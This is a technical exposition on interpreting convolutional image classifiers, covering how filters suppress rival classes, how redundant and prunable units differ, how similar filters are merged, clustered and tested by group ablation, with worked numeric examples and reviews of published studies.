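A filter can help a class win by lowering the scores of its rivals. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of filter *i*, and *v*<sub>ci</sub> and *v*<sub>ri</sub> are its weights for class *c* and a rival *r*, the lead of *c* over *r* is, apart from any biases,

$$s_c - s_r = \sum_i (v_{ci} - v_{ri})\,a_i$$

Suppose a filter has an activation of 2, a weight of 0 for "ski resort" and a weight of −2 for "mountain". For an image of a ski resort, "ski resort" scores 6 and "mountain" scores 8 without the filter. The filter lowers "mountain" to 4, so the network gives the right answer. Ablation detects this filter because turning it off lowers accuracy on ski resorts. NeurFlow would miss it because it starts from the "ski resort" score alone, which this filter does not affect.

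NeurFlow uses only images that the network assigned to the chosen class, so it can also miss filters that stop the network from choosing that class too often. For example, a filter that lowers the "ski resort" score on photographs of bedrooms may never respond to ski resorts. Similarly, Hamblin and colleagues found that right-angled corners inhibit the circle filter, and they could isolate the kernels responsible only by running the search on drawings of corners.

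It is unclear how much networks rely on lowering the scores of rival classes. Bau and colleagues report that the filters most important to a class mostly respond more strongly when that class is present. This suggests that they mainly provide evidence for the class, but a filter can raise one score and lower others at the same time. Tzach and colleagues found that filters do both on average. When an image's label is in a filter's label set, the filter gives negative outputs for labels outside the set, such as the −5 for "car" in the table above. Their method ignores these negative values when it forms label sets.

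The pruned VGG-11 offers some evidence that the network does not need this direct suppression. Removing 95% of the connections to the output layer disconnected filters from the labels they did not support, including those they suppressed, and accuracy barely changed. Suppression could still happen in earlier layers, and average accuracy over 100 labels might hide a few pairs of similar classes that need direct suppression.

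To explain why a network chose one class over a rival, an investigator can score filters by their effect on the lead *s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>r</sub>, using images of both classes. An experiment by Bau and colleagues supports examining both classes. They made tiny changes to a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. Filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while filters for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 altered images, the filters whose activity changed most were those most important to the original class and to the new one.

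## Telling duplicate filters from removable ones

A network can do without a filter for two reasons. Another filter may carry the same information, as A does for B in the four-filter example, or the later layers may not use its output, as with D. Accuracy after removal is the same in both cases, but they need different explanations because A and B both contribute to the network's output and D does not.

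*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) defines a filter as redundant if its activations can be computed as a weighted sum of other filters' activations in the same layer, and as prunable if removing it leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged. Redundancy depends only on the activations within a layer, while prunability also depends on how later layers use them.

### One property without the other

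To prove that either property can occur alone, Casper and colleagues doubled a network's width in three ways that leave its output unchanged. The table applies their constructions to a single unit with activation 2 and outgoing weight 3, which contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to the output.

| Added unit | Outgoing weights (original, added) | Output | Output without the added unit | Added unit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
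| A copy | 3, 0 | 6 | 6 | redundant and prunable |
| An unrelated unit | 3, 0 | 6 | 6 | only prunable |
| A copy | 51.5, −48.5 | 6 | 103 | only redundant |

In the last row, the two copies contribute 103 and −97, which nearly cancel. Deleting either copy changes the output drastically, even though the other has exactly the same activations. In general, the construction splits a weight θ into ½(θ + *b*) and ½(θ − *b*), and a larger *b* makes the copies harder to remove.

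Casper and colleagues also distinguish between removing units singly and removing them together, which matters for interchangeable filters such as A and B.

### Counting redundant and prunable units

To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues switched off random sets of units of increasing size and estimated what share they could switch off before the network's answers changed on 20% of the test images. They used random sets because no efficient method is known for finding the largest removable set. Counting unchanged answers is a stricter test than accuracy, since two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the images. Still, 20% is a loose limit for calling a network "almost unchanged", although the trends were similar at other limits.

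To measure redundancy, they used principal component analysis, which replaces the filters' activations with a smaller set of weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of the variance as possible. If 40 components capture 95% of the variance in a layer of 64 filters, the layer has 24 redundant filters by this measure, though the analysis doesn't identify which ones.

In the four-filter example, two components explain 99.9% of the variance, so two filters would count as redundant. One counts as redundant because B is always three times A. The other does because there are so few images. On these four images, C happens to be close to 3 − 0.75*A* − 0.6*D*, which is exact for images 1, 2 and 4 and gives 1.5 instead of 1 for image 3.

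The two measures also use different units. For redundancy, the unit is a whole filter, and each position in its feature map is another observation of that filter. Prunability treats every position as a separate unit, so switching off 30% of them at random leaves each filter working over most of the image. This is much milder than removing 30% of the filters, so the prunability results are only indirect evidence about whole filters.

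### What happens in wider networks

Casper and colleagues wanted to know why networks with more units per layer don't become less accurate on new images, even though they can memorize more of the training data. They trained the same designs at widths from a quarter to four times the normal size.

| Data | Networks | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | ¼ to 4 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | ¼ to 1, and ¼ to 4 for a single layer |
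| CIFAR-10 | a small AlexNet, ResNet56 | ¼ to 4 |
| Random numbers, labelled by a small random network | networks with one hidden layer | ¼ to 4 |

They summarized the growth with a gain, *g*, the average factor by which the number of redundant or prunable units rises when the width doubles. In an untrained network with random weights, *g* should be 2, because both counts grow in proportion to width. In the trained networks, *g* was above 2 except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels.

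Even when the gain *g* is above 2, some of the added filters can be non-redundant. If a layer of 100 filters has 20 redundant ones and *g* is 2.5, doubling the layer gives 50 redundant filters and 150 others. The redundant share rises from 20% to 25%, but the layer also gains 70 non-redundant filters. Casper and colleagues found that the number of non-redundant and non-prunable units kept growing with width, but less than doubled each time the width doubled.

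The random starting weights influenced how many units became prunable and how many became redundant. The AlexNets started from one of three standard schemes, Glorot, He or LeCun, which differ in how widely they spread the weights around zero. Schemes that produced more prunable units produced fewer redundant ones. Accuracy held up as the networks got wider under all three schemes. The variance of the starting weights mattered much more than the shape of their distribution. In the networks trained on 10,000 random numbers per example, the smallest starting weights led to the most redundancy.

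Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can therefore need different simplification methods, with pruning suited to one and merging duplicate filters suited to the other. Dropout (randomly switching off units during training), weight decay and altered copies of the training images mattered less, with only modest effects.

Redundancy also doesn't show that a network has learned something general. Networks became more redundant as they grew wider even when they had memorized random labels for the CIFAR-10 images, which gave them nothing general to learn.

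Casper and colleagues also tested whether the extra units make wide networks harder to interpret. They synthesized images for eight units per layer and measured the images' smoothness. In ResNet18, the narrow network's images were clearly smoother only in the last of four blocks. In two layers of Inception-v3, the wide network's images were smoother. Smoothness is a crude measure of interpretability, and eight units is a small sample, so the question remains open.

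### Merging instead of deleting

When one feature map is an exact multiple of another, an investigator can remove it without changing the network's output at all. Suppose that B's map is *c* times A's map at every position of every image, and that a filter in the next layer applies weights *w*<sub>A</sub> to A's map and *w*<sub>B</sub> to B's. Its input from the two is

$$w_A * M_A + w_B * M_B = (w_A + c\,w_B) * M_A$$

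The investigator deletes B and, for every filter in the next layer, replaces *w*<sub>A</sub> with *w*<sub>A</sub> + *c* *w*<sub>B</sub>. In the four-filter example, *s* = *A* + *B*/3 + 2*C* and *c* is 3, so A's weight becomes 1 + 3 × ⅓ = 2.

| Change | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Delete B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Merge B into A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

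Simply deleting B halves the score of image 1. The classifications stay correct only because any score above 3 counts as a "yes". If the threshold were 5, the original network would still classify all four images correctly, but deleting B would cause errors on images 1 and 3. Merging would be harmless at any threshold. B is therefore redundant at both thresholds, but prunable only at the lower one.

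Two filters can have proportional average outputs and still not be safe to merge. The two edge filters have equal means on the row 2, 2, 8, 8, 2, 2, but the dark-to-light filter outputs 6, 6, 0, 0 and the light-to-dark filter outputs 0, 0, 6, 6. A filter in the next layer could detect the bright bar by adding the dark-to-light response at one position to the light-to-dark response two positions further on, with a bias of −10. Its output at the first position is 6 + 6 − 10 = 2. Merging the second edge filter into the first with *c* = 1 changes the sum to 6 + 0 − 10 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the next-layer filter no longer detects the bar.

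The end of many classifiers is an exception, because the network averages each of the last feature maps over all positions before it computes the class scores. The scores depend only on these averages, so two filters whose averages have the same ratio on every image can be merged without changing the scores. The four-filter example works for this reason, since *s* uses one number per filter and image. Averages over whole classes don't justify merging filters in any layer, because they hide differences between images.

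### Rebuilding a filter from several others

The same algebra applies to a filter whose map is a weighted sum of several other filters' maps. If *M*<sub>j</sub> = ∑*c*<sub>i</sub>*M*<sub>i</sub>, deleting filter *j* and adding *c*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>j</sub> to the weights on each map *M*<sub>i</sub> preserves the output. *Neuron Merging* (2020) puts these coefficients in a matrix and multiplies the next layer's weights by it.

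Real filters are rarely exact sums of others, so Casper and colleagues give a version that minimizes the error. The matrix *A* has a row for each example and a column for each unit, *A*′ has only the columns of the units to be kept, and *W* contains the original outgoing weights. The best new weights are

$$W' = A'^{+} A\, W$$

where *A*′<sup>+</sup> is the matrix that gives the least-squares solution. Vadera and Ameen describe two earlier pruning methods with the same aim. One inserts an extra layer that approximates the removed maps from the remaining ones, and the other, ThiNet, refits the remaining weights by least squares. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) keeps filters whose responses differ as much as possible, then uses them to reproduce the predictable part of the rest.

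A good fit on the probe images can make a filter look redundant when it isn't. After merging B into A, an investigator could replace C with the approximation above, 3 − 0.75*A* − 0.6*D*. The score becomes *s* = 6 + 0.5*A* − 1.2*D*, which gives 8, 6, 7 and 0 on the four probe images, so every answer is still right. But on a blank image, which activates none of the filters and was not in the probe set, the original network scores 0 and answers "no", while the rebuilt one scores 6 and answers "yes".

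For this reason, the investigator should fit the coefficients on one set of images and run the test on another. The test compares the network's outputs after deleting the filter with its outputs after replacing the filter with its reconstruction. If only the reconstruction preserves the outputs, the filter is redundant, but the network uses the information it carries. If deletion also preserves them, the filter is prunable, and the quality of the reconstruction shows whether the filter is also redundant.

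### Near-duplicates are rarer in convolutional layers

RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller counted near-duplicate filters in small CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They treated two filters as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their weights exceeded a threshold, and grouped filters linked by a chain of such pairs. In a fully connected network, where every first-layer unit has a weight for every pixel, duplicates became much more common as that layer grew. With a threshold of 0.9, 100 units formed 91 groups, 500 units formed 277, and 1,000 units formed 356.

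In a convolutional network tested with the same three first-layer sizes, near-duplicates were uncommon in the first layer and absent from the later ones. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rarely learn the same filter twice because they have fewer parameters and overfit less. Another likely reason is that a convolutional filter slides over the whole image, so the network needs only one copy to detect a pattern everywhere.

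Their count includes only filters with nearly parallel weights, so it would leave out a filter that detects the same edge as another filter but one pixel further along, or a filter that equals a weighted sum of five others. A low count is therefore compatible with the considerable redundancy that Casper and colleagues found in convolutional networks.

To merge a group of similar filters, RoyChowdhury and colleagues scaled each filter's weights to unit length and multiplied its outgoing weights by the original length, which leaves the output of a ReLU network unchanged. They then replaced the group with its average filter and added up the outgoing weights. In the fully connected network, merging reduced accuracy less than deleting the same number of units with the smallest weights. In the convolutional network, deleting the filters with the smallest weights worked as well as merging or better.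 With strict similarity thresholds, there was almost nothing to merge, and with loose ones, the merged filters were too different. Vadera and Ameen's summary of the study, that the similarity method retains accuracy better, is true only of the fully connected network.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also tracked the similarities between units during training. In a fully connected layer of 500 units, groups of nearly identical units formed at the first sharp drop in the error, then gradually became more distinct. Wider layers contained finer distinctions. For example, a narrow layer might have one detector for brown, while a wide one might have separate detectors for auburn and chestnut. Some near-duplicates may therefore detect slightly different features, and merging them would erase that difference.

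### Keeping one filter per cluster

Cluster-based pruning groups similar filters and removes some from each group, to avoid losing every filter of one type. Qin, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning*, applied this to VGG-16. They synthesized the image that most activates each filter and ran k-means on the pixels of those images. The 13 convolutional layers had 14 to 61 clusters each, 387 in total, and 93% of the 4,224 filters fell into a cluster. They did not prune the rest because those filters resembled no others. They removed about the same share of every cluster within a layer, starting with the filters whose activations had the least influence on the error.

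The accuracies before retraining are the most informative. Qin and colleagues compared their method with Taylor pruning on CIFAR-10, removing equal numbers of filters.

| Network | Original | Taylor, before retraining | Clusters, before retraining | Taylor, after | Clusters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 90.05% | 85.29% | 87.88% | 89.42% | 90.04% |
| VGG-16 | 93.25% | 73.24% | 91.13% | 92.31% | 93.30% |
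| ResNet-56 | 92.85% | 76.32% | 81.13% | 92.01% | 93.30% |

Removing 45% of VGG-16's filters lowered its score by only about two points, so removing filters evenly across the clusters clearly did less damage than removing them by individual rank. This fits the idea that filters in a cluster can replace each other. But the comparison has no control with random clusters of the same sizes, which would also spread the removals. Comparing images pixel by pixel is also crude, because two images of the same stripes can differ at most pixels if one is shifted slightly.

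In *Improve Convolutional Neural Network Pruning by Maximizing Filter Variety* (2022), Hubens, Mancas and colleagues dealt with the pixel problem by passing the synthesized images through a trained AlexNet and clustering the resulting features. They then kept one filter per cluster. They argue that a filter with small weights may be the only one that detects something rare, and that ordinary weight-based pruning would remove it while keeping several copies of a common type.

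Adding the clustering step raised accuracy in nearly all of Hubens and colleagues' tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. At the heaviest pruning of VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, with filters selected by L1 norm, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 39.3%. In the same test on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, it fell slightly from 79.2% to 79.0%. They fine-tuned the network after pruning each layer, so the results show that varied filters are a good basis for further training, but not that the original network depended on its rare filters.

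A rare filter can also be useless. If the clusters are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, keeping one filter per cluster preserves D, which has no effect on the output. If k-means is set to make two clusters and produces {A, B} and {C, D}, keeping the more active filter of each pair leaves B and D, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Greedy pruning by accuracy doesn't depend on the clusters being right, and in AlexNet it still left at least one filter in most visual groups.

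### Adding outgoing weights to the comparison

*CUP* (Duggal, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) clusters filters by their incoming and outgoing weights together. If two filters have the same incoming weights and bias, their maps are identical and the merging algebra applies. If they have the same outgoing weights, the next layer uses only the sum of their maps, so Duggal and colleagues suggest that one filter computing that sum could replace both.

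With a ReLU, a single filter may not be able to replace both. The sum of the two opposite edge filters' maps is 6 at an edge in either direction and 0 on a flat area. As the input changes from a strong dark-to-light edge through flat to a strong light-to-dark edge, a single filter's response can only rise or only fall, so it can't be high at both ends and zero in the middle. Two filters with equal outgoing weights therefore have the same effect downstream, but the network may still need both.

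CUP represents each filter by the size of each incoming kernel, the bias and the outgoing weights, then groups the filters by agglomerative clustering. It keeps the filter with the largest values in each cluster and deletes the rest, without adding their outgoing weights to those of the one it keeps. Duggal and colleagues tested CUP on a fully connected network for handwritten digits and cut the network's hidden layers from 500 and 300 units to 100 and 60.

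| Method | Accuracy lost before retraining | Accuracy lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.04 points | 0.18 |
| L1 norm | 18.48 | 0.25 |
| CUP | 13.26 | 0.00 |

Retraining almost eliminates the differences, and random removal then outperforms the L1 norm. Using both sets of weights worked better than using either alone. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) also reports that outgoing weights help find similar neurons, though in networks with a different nonlinearity.

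Some methods make filters similar before removing them. In *Leveraging Filter Correlations for Deep Model Compression*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2018) find highly correlated pairs of filters, train the network further to make each pair as correlated as possible, and then remove one filter from each pair. This limits the damage from deletion, but the duplicates are partly a product of the extra training.

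### What successful merging reveals

Model folding, a recent compression method, merges similar filters without any images or retraining. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, run k-means on the incoming and outgoing weights and replace each cluster with its average. Averaging filters that are not identical weakens the signal, because their differences partly cancel. If *N* filters each have a variance of 1 and their average correlation is *r*, the variance of their mean is

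$$\frac{N + (N^2 - N)\,r}{N^2}$$

The average of four filters with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.625, so Wang and colleagues multiply it by 1.26 to restore a variance of 1. They estimate the correlation from the weights, or adjust the network with synthetic images. After they removed 70% of the weights from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the folded network was still more than 80% accurate, whereas networks pruned by weight size did little better than chance.

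Merging has an advantage over deletion even when filters have nothing in common, so that advantage doesn't show that most of the removed filters were near-duplicates. *Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any way of pruning a layer to *k* filters, there is a way of folding (merging) it to *k* + 1 that stays at least as close to the original weights. The proof puts all the filters that pruning would delete into one extra cluster and replaces each with the cluster's average instead of zero. For two unrelated filters with weights (3, 0) and (0, 4), deleting both gives a squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, while replacing both with their average, (1.5, 2), gives 12.5.

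Saukh and colleagues compared folding with pruning at equal sizes on more than 1,000 trained networks. Folding was usually more accurate, especially when they removed a large share of the filters. The difference was smaller when they removed few, and pruning was more accurate under some training settings, such as very high learning rates with the Adam training algorithm. To tell whether a network contains duplicates, an investigator therefore needs to examine the filters' responses as well as accuracy after merging.

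*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) applies a stricter test of this type, merging two neurons only if their activations are similar and both are active on nearly the same examples. Wang and colleagues also compared responses directly, by pairing each filter in VGG11 with the one that responded most like it. The correlations within these pairs were stronger in a version three times as wide. This is better evidence that wide networks contain near-duplicates than the accuracy of the folded network is.

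## Checking whether filters that respond alike also act alike

In the four-filter example, A and B respond alike and act alike. Suppose the network computes *s* = 5*A* − *B* + 2*C* rather than *A* + *B*/3 + 2*C*. B is three times A on all four images, so both rules reduce to 2*A* + 2*C* and give the same scores. The activations are also the same, so A and B still have a correlation of 1. But removing A no longer has the same effect as removing B.

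| Filters removed | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −12 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 50 points |
| B | 20 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 points |
| A and B | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 50 points |

Under the first rule, the network could lose either A or B without making a mistake. Under the new rule, it can't lose A without making a mistake, and removing B raises the scores of images 1 and 3. Clustering by activation groups A and B together in both networks. Describing that group as evidence for "yes" would be right for both filters in the first network but wrong for B in the second.

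The two networks' outputs also stop matching once B is no longer three times A. On a new image where A is 2 and the other filters are 0, the first network scores 2 and outputs "no", while the second scores 10 and outputs "yes".

### Upstream and downstream similarity

Two filters have upstream similarity if similar inputs drive them, and downstream similarity if they affect the output in similar ways. Lange and colleagues compared two measures of each type to find out whether they produce the same clusters.

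Their first upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two units' activations. The second, input sensitivity, asks whether the same small changes to an image would change both units. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of unit *i*, *x*<sub>p</sub> is the brightness of pixel *p*, and *K* is the number of images, it is

$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_p \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

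For an active unit in the first layer, these slopes are its weights, so two such units are similar if they have large weights on the same pixels.

Output sensitivity, the first downstream measure, applies the same idea to the other end of the network. It replaces the pixels with the class scores *y*<sub>c</sub>:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_c \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

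Suppose a small increase in one unit raises the score for the digit 3 twice as much as the score for 8, and doesn't change the score for any other digit. A second unit with the same effect is highly similar to it. A third unit that affects only the score for 7 has a similarity of zero to both.

The last measure uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss *L*:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i\,\partial a_j}\right|$$

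The second derivative for two units is large when changing one unit alters how much the loss depends on the other. If the loss in the new four-filter network were (*s* − *t*)², where *t* is a target score, the second derivative for A and B would be 2 × 5 × (−1) = −10. Raising B by 1 would then lower the slope of the loss with respect to A by 10.

All four measures take absolute values, so none of them reveals the conflict between A and B. With a single output, the normalized output sensitivity measure gives A and B a similarity of |5 × (−1)| / √(25 × 1) = 1, a perfect match. Lange and colleagues' comparison detects units that respond alike but affect different outputs, but it treats units with opposite effects on the same output as similar. Determining which answer a filter supports requires keeping the sign of its effect.

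### Two sets of clusters from one layer

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings for regularization, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on details of its training data. The settings covered L1 penalties (on the weights' absolute values), L2 penalties (on their squares) and dropout at rates from 5% to 70%. Lange and colleagues discarded 21 networks that were less than 80% accurate, which left 249.

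They computed each of the four measures on held-out images, with and without normalization, and grouped the units by maximizing modularity *Q*. This produced eight sets of clusters for every layer. They compared these sets in pairs using a score between 0 and 1 that is high when one set predicts the other well.

Different upstream measures usually produced similar clusters, as did different downstream measures. But upstream clusters had little in common with downstream clusters. Each comparison used the same layer of the same network, so the disagreement comes from the choice of measure.

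The agreement behind these averages varied with regularization. With weak regularization, even the upstream measures agreed little with one another, but they agreed more as regularization became stronger. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream clusters also agreed moderately with those from the unnormalized downstream measures.

The split between the two types of similarity was slightly wider in 500 untrained networks than in the trained ones, which makes sense because random outgoing weights are unrelated to random incoming weights. Training seems to have brought the two types only a little closer together. Most of the agreement among the downstream measures was also present before training, so it is poor evidence of learned organization. Agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training.

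Layers typically divided into two to six clusters, about as many as in untrained networks. Lange and colleagues suspect that this number reflects the MNIST images more than what the networks learned.

### Dropout and near-copies

Dropout raised *Q* more than either weight penalty did, especially by the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower *Q* by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but units within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can supply similar information when training switches a unit off.

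A high *Q* can therefore mean that a layer has many duplicate filters rather than separate parts with different functions. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the increase has little to do with what people usually mean by a module. Anyone who sees unusually clear clusters in a network trained with dropout should first check how many filters are redundant.

It is less clear that dropout has such a strong effect in convolutional networks. In the *Frivolous Units* experiments, which included several convolutional networks, dropout changed redundancy only modestly. Those experiments measured redundancy across a whole layer rather than similarity within clusters, so the two results don't directly conflict.

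Lange and colleagues used small, fully connected networks, which have no filters or feature maps. They also say it is not obvious that recognizing MNIST digits divides into meaningful subtasks. They expect the disagreement between upstream and downstream clusters to hold more widely, but leave larger networks and more structured data to future work.

### Convolutional filters with opposite roles

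Four filters in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet are a convolutional counterpart to A and B. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, filters 7, 94, 446 and 357 all respond to objects such as buttons and keys. Yet the filters for round buttons count against "laptop", while filter 357 counts in its favour. For "remote control", the roles are nearly reversed.

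"Buttons and keys" reasonably describes what activates this group, but no single description fits how its filters affect the "laptop" score. Telling the two classes apart depends on the small differences between these filters. One example cannot show how common such groups are. The evidence is also indirect, because layer-wise relevance propagation estimates each filter's contribution without removing the filter.

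The same method can also describe a filter by the images in which it contributes most to a particular class score, rather than those that activate it most. This is called relevance maximization. In a VGG-16, the images in which filter 274 contributes most to "dog" show fur. A filter can have a separate set of images for each class it affects. If two filters share their most activating images but have different sets for the class of interest, there is reason to doubt that they have the same function.

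### Removing a whole cluster

The direct test of a cluster is to switch off all its filters together and measure how much accuracy the network loses. The loss is hard to interpret alone, because removing 30 filters usually does more harm than removing three, and some layers are more fragile than others. Researchers therefore also switch off random groups of the same size from the same layer. If removing the cluster lowers accuracy more than removing almost any one of the random groups, its filters are collectively more important than their number explains.

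Removing the cluster, A and B, from the new four-filter network causes a 50-point drop. Removing each of the other five pairs causes drops of 75, 50, 25, 25 and 0 points, an average of 35, so the cluster is not unusual. With the original output rule, removing the cluster again causes a 50-point drop, while the average for the other pairs is 25.

The cluster costs the same in both networks because removing A and B leaves the same score, 2*C*. Group ablation thus measures the combined contribution of a cluster, but it doesn't reveal whether the members work together or against each other. For that, the investigator has to remove them separately and record how each removal changes the class scores. Subtracting the score without the filter from the original score gives each filter's effect on the four images:

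| Output rule | Effect of A | Effect of B | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* + *B*/3 + 2*C* | 4, 0, 2, 0 | 4, 0, 2, 0 | 1 |
| 5*A* − *B* + 2*C* | 20, 0, 10, 0 | −12, 0, −6, 0 | −1 |

In a classifier with many classes, each filter's list would have an entry for each pair of image and class. The investigator could cluster these lists too and use the adjusted Rand index to compare the resulting clusters with the activation clusters.

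An important cluster can also look dispensable if its filters have opposite effects. The two identical units contributed 103 and −97 to an output, which sum to only 6, so removing both changes the output far less than removing either one.

### Clusters from weights and from activations

In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) ran group ablation on clusters from several convolutional networks. They treated each filter as a node in a graph and linked the nodes in two ways.

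The first method clusters filters using only their weights, so it needs no images. It links filters in neighbouring layers, and the strength of each link is the sum of the absolute values in the kernel between the two filters, adjusted for batch normalization. Filters in the same layer have no direct link, but they are clustered together because they connect strongly to the same filters before or after them. The clusters therefore combine upstream and downstream information.

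The second method uses activations. It measures the strength of a link as the squared Spearman correlation between two filters' pre-ReLU responses to a set of validation images, so these clusters depend only on computation upstream of those responses. Both methods discard signs, so an inhibitory connection counts as much as an excitatory one, and filters that respond in opposite ways can share a cluster.

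Hod and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which divides the graph into groups by cutting it where the links are weak relative to each group's total links. They clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time, using 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They split any cluster that spanned several layers into one part per layer, and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

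An illustrative experiment used a task with an obvious division of labour. Fully connected networks received two half-width digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. Almost all first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and did so more clearly than random groups.

### Measuring the damage

With 19 random groups, a cluster can have any rank *r* from 1, for the most damage, to 20, for the least. Hod and colleagues converted the rank to *p* = (*r* − 0.5)/20 and combined the *n* clusters of a network into a Fisher statistic. Scaled so that networks of different sizes are comparable, it is

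$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A cluster that does more damage than all 19 random groups adds 3.69 to the sum, and one that does less damage than all of them adds 0.03. If clusters were no different from random groups, *F* would average 0.98. A few very damaging clusters can raise *F* well above 0.98 even when many others are harmless.

The effect measure instead describes the average cluster. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy lost by removing cluster *i*, and μ<sub>i</sub> is the average loss for its random groups, then

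$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2x_i}{x_i+\mu_i}$$

A value of 1 means that a cluster does as much damage as the average random group, and 1.05 means about 10% more.

They also calculated *E* for two other quantities, the class range and the image score. The class range is the largest accuracy loss for any class minus the smallest. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 30 points on ships and 2 on cats, and every other class falls in between, the range is 28. A wide range suggests that the cluster helps recognize particular classes. The image score is how strongly a single synthesized image can activate all the cluster's filters together.

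The table shows the results for clusters found in the whole network at once. Hod and colleagues trained five copies of each of the two smaller networks and used pretrained ImageNet networks.

| Network | Clusters from | *F*, damage | *E*, damage | *E*, class range | *E*, image score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers, MNIST | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| | activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
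| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| | activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| | activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |
| | activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |

*F* for damage is above 0.98 in every row, so each method found a greater number of highly damaging clusters than chance would produce. The evidence is strongest for VGG-16, where the average cluster from weights did roughly 40 to 50% more damage than random groups. In most of the other rows, *E* is below 1. Hod and colleagues conclude that their methods find some important clusters, but the average cluster is not necessarily important.

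*E* can fall below 1 even when clusters do as much damage on average as random groups. If half the clusters did twice as much damage as random groups and the other half did none, the average damage would be the same, but *E* would be (1.33 + 0)/2 = 0.67. Any variation between clusters lowers *E* in this way, so even randomly chosen groups would tend to score below 1. The 0.68 for the CIFAR-10 network is compatible with a few vital clusters among many dispensable ones.

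The random groups matched the clusters in size and layer but not in other respects. Clustering by weights could group together filters with unusually strong connections, and removing those would do more damage whether or not they shared a function. Random groups with a similar average weight or activation would be a stricter control. Testing one particular cluster also requires more than 19 random groups, because a cluster no different from those 19 would still be the most damaging one time in 20 by chance.

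### A shared subject without a shared class

In the class-range results, which bear most directly on this question, removing a cluster spread the damage more evenly over the classes than removing a random group did, in every row of the table. In a second test, the network's output on the image synthesized for each cluster showed little sign that clusters favoured particular classes. The image scores were usually higher for clusters than for random groups, most consistently in the ImageNet networks. Hod and colleagues therefore describe the clusters as coherent in the input features they detect but not in the classes they support.

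Some of the evidence for shared input features is circular. Filters whose activations rise together are usually easier to activate with one image, so activation clusters should do well on the image score. In the CIFAR-10 network, activation clusters scored 1.33 and weight clusters scored 0.87. Weight clusters in VGG-16 (1.04) and VGG-19 (1.06) scored lower than 1.33, but their results are more informative because those clusters were formed without using activations.

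Across all their tests, Hod and colleagues saw no clear advantage to clustering by weights or by activations, or to clustering layer by layer. They got broadly similar results when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with 8 and 12 clusters.

Duplicate filters could produce these results without any division into subtasks. Removing a random group of filters usually leaves some copies of a filter in place, but removing a cluster of duplicates takes out all of them. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think duplicates are not the whole explanation. Activation clusters should contain more duplicates than weight clusters, yet removing them was not reliably more damaging. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight decay, and these networks should have fewer duplicates. For activation clusters found layer by layer, *E* for damage rose from 0.96 to 1.05 in those networks.

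The second argument is weaker than it could be, because nobody counted the duplicates in either set of networks. For the networks without dropout, the appendix also gives the same figures for the image tests as for the removal tests, apparently by mistake, so only the removal results are usable.

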